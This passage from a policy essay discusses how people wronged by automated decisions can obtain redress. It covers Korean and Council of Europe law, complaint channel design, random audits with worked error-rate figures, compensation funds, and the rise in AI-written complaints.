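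An older Korean law, the Personal Information Protection Act, does more for her. Since March 2024 it has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or ask for an explanation or review. If her refusal is valid, the company generally has to stop applying the decision or have a human reconsider it. She cannot refuse a decision that she consented to or that a contract required, but she can still ask for an explanation. If a company breaks the act and causes her a loss, it has to pay unless it proves that it acted neither deliberately nor carelessly. This helps her, but she still has to prove the loss.

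### An international minimum

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada in 2025. Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" when AI systems violate human rights. Affected people should get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced, and be able to complain to an authority.

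This is a sensible minimum, and it covers AI-assisted decisions. But the treaty lets each country decide what form the remedy takes and how to address private companies. It binds only countries that ratify it, and only after five signatories have done so, including at least three Council members. It does not allow anyone to sue a landlord or lender directly. A wrongly refused loan might not qualify for a remedy unless the refusal also breached a human right, for example through discrimination.

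Most countries lack even the basic conditions for redress. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Only 28 had independent oversight bodies for AI, and 18% required governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. Someone whose welfare benefits stop may therefore be unable to find out that software was involved, and may have no specialist body to ask.

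Having a law is also weak evidence that people can use it. The index found signs of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework, and 45% in developing countries. Most frameworks there are also non-binding, so people could not rely on them in court. These figures overstate access to redress, because a government can count as implementing a policy without having corrected any wrong decisions.

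## How should a redress channel be designed?

Most of these laws leave organisations to decide how to handle complaints day to day. A good channel corrects the decision for the person who complains and also finds other people with the same problem. Finding them requires random audits, because too few people complain.

### From notice to correction

A deployer should send notice with every adverse decision, without waiting for a request. The notice should state that software was involved, list the data it used about the person and explain how to complain. The list matters most because it lets people spot errors, such as a stranger's debt on a borrower's record. Police may need to delay notice during an investigation, but the defendant should have it before any hearing that relies on the software's match.

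Complaining should be free and quick. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for easy filing, plain-language notice of rights and support for the people affected. A short form could ask for the decision number, what is wrong and any documents, with a phone line for people who can't use it. Proposals differ on how easy filing should be. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists fees and request limits as the fastest ways to control a surge in requests, but warns that such barriers fall hardest on poorer people. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, opposes bringing back such barriers and prefers changes that help many people at once.

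The deployer then has to choose whether its decision takes effect during the review. It can suspend the decision until the review is over, or let it stand but review it quickly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for short, published deadlines.

Whether a decision should be suspended during the review depends on the kind of decision. In the hypothetical agency from earlier, 160 of the 500 people who complained, or 32%, had been wronged. Suppose that wrongly stopping a £1 payment does £3 of harm, while an undeserved £1 payment costs the public £1. For each £1 at stake, stopping payments during the review causes expected harm of 0.32 × £3 = £0.96, and continuing them causes 0.68 × £1 = £0.68, so the agency should keep paying. Leaving an account open is riskier for a bank that suspects fraud, since a thief could empty it within the hour, but the bank could still let the customer draw enough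 for food and rent. When a loan is refused, there is nothing to suspend, so the applicant needs a fast answer instead.

Someone who did not make the decision should investigate the complaint, with access to the file and logs and the power to reverse the decision. Two weeks is a reasonable time limit when a person has lost her income, and a month is reasonable in most other cases. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that silence after the deadline should not count as a refusal. Treating silence as a win for the complainant would be risky, since a backlog would then reverse correct decisions along with wrong ones. Sending overdue cases automatically to an ombudsman or another outside reviewer avoids both problems. That reviewer should be able to order a reversal, at least against private companies.

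Finally, errors have to be reported to the people who maintain the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the complaints procedure for a municipality's algorithm, in which complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case. According to its documents, the municipality did not track error metrics, so staff might settle each complaint separately without the developers learning of a shared fault. To prevent this, the reviewer should record the cause of every confirmed error, the model version and the source of the data. The deployer's contract should require the provider to respond by a fixed date. Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI systems to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure, so the deployer should also test the repair before closing the case.

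### Why complaints need random audits

People who complain don't represent everyone who received a wrong decision. In Cook County, where an algorithm values homes for property tax, *Fairness Drift* found that appeals and the resulting reductions both rose steeply with home value. Appeals did not undo the fairness gains from an earlier reform of the algorithm, but an assessor who relied only on appeals to find faults would learn most about the errors that affect owners of expensive homes.

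At the hypothetical agency, complaints correct 112 of the 4,000 errors in 100,000 decisions a year. If auditors recheck 1,000 decisions chosen at random, they should find about 40 errors. The usual 95% margin of error, where p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions checked, is:

**1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012**

The agency would therefore know that its error rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. Complaints could never have told it that.

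The auditors should also record why each decision was wrong. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors come from one data feed, such as a file of earnings from another department. That is 2% of the sample, so the feed has probably caused about 2,000 errors among the 100,000 decisions. Correcting the feed and redoing every decision that used it would fix these errors, roughly 18 times as many as complaints did.

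| | Complaints alone | Audit and look-back review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people review | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost at £200 a case | £100,000 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Errors corrected | 112 | About 2,000 | About 2,075 |
| Cost per corrected error | £893 | About £100 | About £145 |

These costs apply only if the correct data exist and software can rerun the decisions for almost nothing. If 10,000 decisions used the feed and staff had to redo each one by hand at £200, the agency would spend another £2 million, and each correction would cost more than £1,000.

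Complaints are still necessary, because audits are bad at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 100 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it included one or two, their errors would not look like a pattern. At the agency's usual rates, four of those 100 people would complain, and a reviewer who read the four complaints together might see what they had in common.

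Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked 1% of the correct decisions in the sample as errors, they would report about 50 errors instead of 40. Having two people check each apparent error separately would help catch these mistakes. Who employs the auditors also matters. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* recommends public funding for universities, regulators and civil society groups, so that the capacity to oversee AI does not depend mainly on the companies being overseen.

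A deployer can also use some of its reviews to check decisions that look suspicious. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a measure of bias. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while a random selection of the same size found 6%. However, the ranking can find only the kind of error it measures, and estimating how common errors are still requires a random sample.

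### When to start a look-back review

A deployer needs a rule for when to start a look-back review. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats deciding what result would lead to further action as a basic choice for any system that pools people's reports. The deployer should make this choice before the reports arrive, because an organisation facing a large bill for redress will be tempted to decide that the evidence is not strong enough.

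Rules that assess each incident separately will miss many faults. For example, 2,000 wrongly stopped benefits from the same data feed add up to more than a minor incident, though each one is minor by the standards of most incident laws. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's law on the most powerful AI models refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. EU rules on technology failures in finance require firms to group incidents that share a root cause.

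Successful appeals could serve as a trigger without an audit, because they set a minimum for the error rate, as they did for insurance denials. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, builds on this point. Suppose a platform promises to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. That implies an error rate of at least 4.7%, so the platform missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or were granted as favours.

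The check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it works only where many people appeal. The hypothetical agency reverses 112 decisions in 100,000, or 0.11%, so it would easily pass a 3% limit even though its true error rate is 4%. Agarwal and colleagues state that passing the check does not show that decisions are good.

For an agency with few complaints, a cluster of complaints with the same cause is a better trigger for an investigation. Suppose every decision relies on one of ten data feeds, and one faulty feed causes half of all the errors. Each sound feed produces about one successful complaint every two months, and the faulty one produces about five a month. The table shows what happens if the agency investigates a feed once it reaches a given number of successful complaints in a month, assuming complaints arrive independently.

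| Trigger | False alarms a year | Average wait before the faulty feed sets it off | Wrong decisions from the feed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 complaint | About 42 | 1 month | 170 |
| 3 complaints | 1 or 2 | 1.1 months | 190 |
| 8 complaints | Almost none | 7.5 months | 1,250 |

The agency can limit the cost of a false alarm by first checking 50 random decisions that used the feed, which costs £10,000 at £200 each. A sound feed would show about one error and the faulty one about 11, so the agency could easily tell them apart. Even so, a trigger of one complaint would cost about £420,000 a year in false alarms and find the fault only a few days sooner than a trigger of three. A trigger of eight would save the agency about £16,000 a year compared with three, but lead to more than 1,000 extra wrong decisions.

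The right number depends on how many people complain. If 1% of the people who learned the basis for a decision complained instead of 10%, the faulty feed would produce about one successful complaint every two months, the same as a sound feed produces at 10%. An agency that receives so few complaints has to rely on its audit.

Checking every month also makes it more likely that an alarming result will appear by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes sequential tests, which account for repeated checks and which health authorities already use to monitor vaccines and medical devices. Some faults can be identified without statistics. For example, if a reviewer finds in a single case that a rule was unlawful, that should be enough to reopen every decision made under it.

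### Who should pay

Compensation could come from the deployer, an insurer or a shared fund. The simplest rule is that the deployer pays, since it chose the system and has the records. It can recover the money from the provider if the model caused the error. Having to pay gives the deployer a reason to prevent errors, but a weak one if few people complain. If each error costs the person £500, the hypothetical agency causes £2 million of harm and pays £56,000 for the 112 errors it corrects. With the audit and look-back review, it would pay more than £1 million. The deployer may also be unable to pay, especially if it is a small company and the fault affected thousands of people.

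Insurance covers that risk. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI, and suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards. An insurer could, for example, require logs and yearly audits. But ordinary liability insurance pays only once the deployer is liable, so the injured person still has to prove her case, now against an insurer experienced in resisting claims. Insurers will also worry that one popular credit model could fail at 50 lenders in the same week.

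A no-fault fund pays people without making them prove that anyone was careless. The best-known example is the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. According to the website PolicyRisk, the program is funded by a tax of $0.75 per dose, has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and holds about $4.6 billion. In return, manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) explains that a person can receive money if the government concedes the claim, the parties settle, or a court official rules for her. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that 85% of the damages reach victims. By contrast, most of the first Horizon settlement went to the company that funded the lawsuit.

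Compensation can be hard to get even from a no-fault fund. A second American fund, which covers injuries from emergency measures such as Covid-19 vaccines, had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004 by 1 June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found 149 of the decided claims eligible, fewer than 2%, and paid 90. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, and some lacked the necessary medical records. But claimants also face a harder procedure than in the older programme, which presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time, and which pays claimants' lawyers. The newer programme requires most claimants to prove the cause and does not pay their lawyers.

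A fund for AI decisions would need a similar presumption. Once an audit confirmed a fault, everyone whose decision it changed should qualify without further proof. The fund would need a higher levy than one for vaccines, which seldom cause serious harm. To compensate all 4,000 errors at £500 each, the hypothetical agency would have to pay £20 per decision. If every deployer paid the same levy, careful ones would subsidise careless ones, so the levy should rise with the error rate that auditors find.

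*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports wide academic support for no-fault compensation when the cause of AI harm is hard to prove, but much less for schemes the state pays for entirely. The objection is that taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits. This is a good objection, but it is weaker when a government agency made the decisions, because taxpayers would pay in any case.

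The deployer should pay for most wrong decisions, since its records usually show what it took or withheld. Compulsory insurance makes sense for private companies that might not survive a large claim. A fund paid for by industry is most useful as a last resort, for people harmed by a deployer that has gone bankrupt or can't be identified.

### Cost, wrongful reversals and gaming

The complaints and audit in the example cost £300,000, or £3 per decision. That is reasonable for a decision about someone's income but too much for one about a £5 refund. The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on the sample size, not on the number of decisions, so a company that makes ten million decisions a year can get the same margin of error from 1,000 reviews, at 2p per decision. Audits cost small deployers the most per decision, but several that use the same product could share one.

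An easier channel will also reverse some correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the 340 unfounded complaints, they create 34 new errors while fixing 112. This is usually an acceptable trade-off for benefits decisions, but it may not be when a platform has suspended a driver for dangerous driving. A deployer can measure how often reviewers wrongly accept complaints by having someone recheck a sample of successful ones without knowing the outcome, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for platforms.

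Some people will abuse a redress channel. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints on to companies, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and 88% concerned credit or consumer reports (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). A fraud analyst blames much of this on "credit washing", in which people dispute genuine debts in the hope that a credit agency will delete them. He reports that 43% of the complaint texts the bureau has published were copied from templates (Frank on Fraud, *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*).

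A copied complaint can still describe a real error, since people with the same problem often use the same advice sheet. ProPublica reports that in one year more than half of over 2.3 million complaints about credit reporting led to some relief. Relief doesn't prove that a complaint was valid, however, because an agency may delete a true debt when checking it would cost more. Reviewers should judge each complaint by the record it disputes. A reviewer who asks the original lender whether the debt exists can reject a false claim regardless of who wrote the letter.

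### Complaints written by AI

Chatbots have made it much easier to write a complaint, and there is decent evidence that this is adding to public bodies' workloads. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 jurisdictions, including only those that officials or another credible source had attributed to AI. Officials had done so in 58 cases. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages. The dataset can't show how much of the growth AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT came out.

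The length of complaints may be a bigger problem than their number, since 90% of the 84 cases involved more complex requests and 60% involved a greater number of requests. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which a lawyers' group for British local government says most complaints have become ten times longer. Some public bodies have responded with word limits or fixed forms.

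The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimates from a small sample that AI probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies it gets to its initial assessments. Some of these replies cite laws and past decisions that do not exist. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of an award, have sent about 200 pages in answer to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. But the service also says AI helps people present a clear case when they are vulnerable or struggle to express themselves in writing. It receives very few complaints about firms' own use of AI.

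AI can also send people to the right office. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, partly because chatbots had recommended it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Its inquiries rose by only 19%, but that increase suggests that some of the new complaints deserved attention.

More complaints improve redress if there are enough staff to review them. If AI tripled the complaint rate among both wronged people and everyone else at the hypothetical agency, it would receive 1,500 complaints a year and could correct 336 errors instead of 112. But if it had staff for only 500 reviews a year, it would correct no more errors than before, and its backlog would grow by 1,000 cases a year.

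A structured form is a better way to manage a long queue of complaints than charging fees. Fees would shorten the queue fastest, but they would deter people with strong cases and no money while barely deterring companies that file thousands of claims. A form can limit the main argument to about a page, accept documents separately and let the reviewer ask for more. Software can then summarise long submissions, check whether cited cases exist and group complaints that describe the same fault. A person should still decide each case, but the findings from one investigation of a shared data feed could be used to answer hundreds of complaints. Schmitz and colleagues warn that redesigning a service usually takes too long once a surge has begun, so agencies should start before then.

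### Appeals against systems that should not be used

A more basic objection is that appeals can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that uses an unlawful or useless model can point to its complaints form, and critics then spend their time on individual cases instead of trying to get the model withdrawn. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that when appeals never change anything, people learn that the process is for show. Pi and colleagues also found organisations using strategic concessions, conceding part of a demand to limit their accountability for the rest. Robodebt fits this pattern, since the government cancelled the debts of people who sued while it kept sending out new ones.

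Refusing to offer appeals would not solve this, because people whose benefits have stopped need money before the argument about the system is settled. But the objection does show that people must be able to use the channel to challenge the system as well as the decision. In the thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) argues that cities should evaluate their AI systems and periodically re-commission them, which would give a city regular chances to drop a bad one. An agency could also commit in advance to suspend a system if an audit puts its error rate clearly above a published limit, or if a reviewer finds its central rule unlawful.

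An error limit can't settle every dispute, because some people would object to software that predicts crime or scores families even if it were accurate. Legislators, rather than complaint staff, should decide whether to allow such uses. The redress channel can help legislators by giving them reliable evidence of how these systems affect people.

### What to publish

Outsiders can judge a channel only if the deployer publishes enough to show both how it handles complaints and how many errors it misses. At least once a year, a deployer should report:

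- the number of decisions, adverse decisions and notices sent
- complaints received, upheld, rejected, withdrawn and still open
- the typical wait, and the wait for the slowest tenth of cases
- the error limit it set beforehand, and the size, result and margin of error of its random audit
- the share of successful complaints that a blind recheck confirmed
- the main causes of error, and the date it repaired each one
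- look-back reviews, with the number of people affected, notified, corrected and paid
- the total paid in compensation

Reversals should be counted in the year of the original decision. Otherwise a deployer will seem to have made more mistakes in a year when it clears an old backlog, and fewer in a year when it lets complaints pile up.

The limit on errors has to be set before the results are known. EU law already requires online platforms to publish a measure of accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it doesn't define accuracy or require a target in advance, so there is no stated standard to judge a platform against. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. With names removed, the register would let someone refused a loan see that 30 other people had reported the same faulty data feed. Alan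 Bates and the other subpostmasters had to find one another to learn that they had the same problem.
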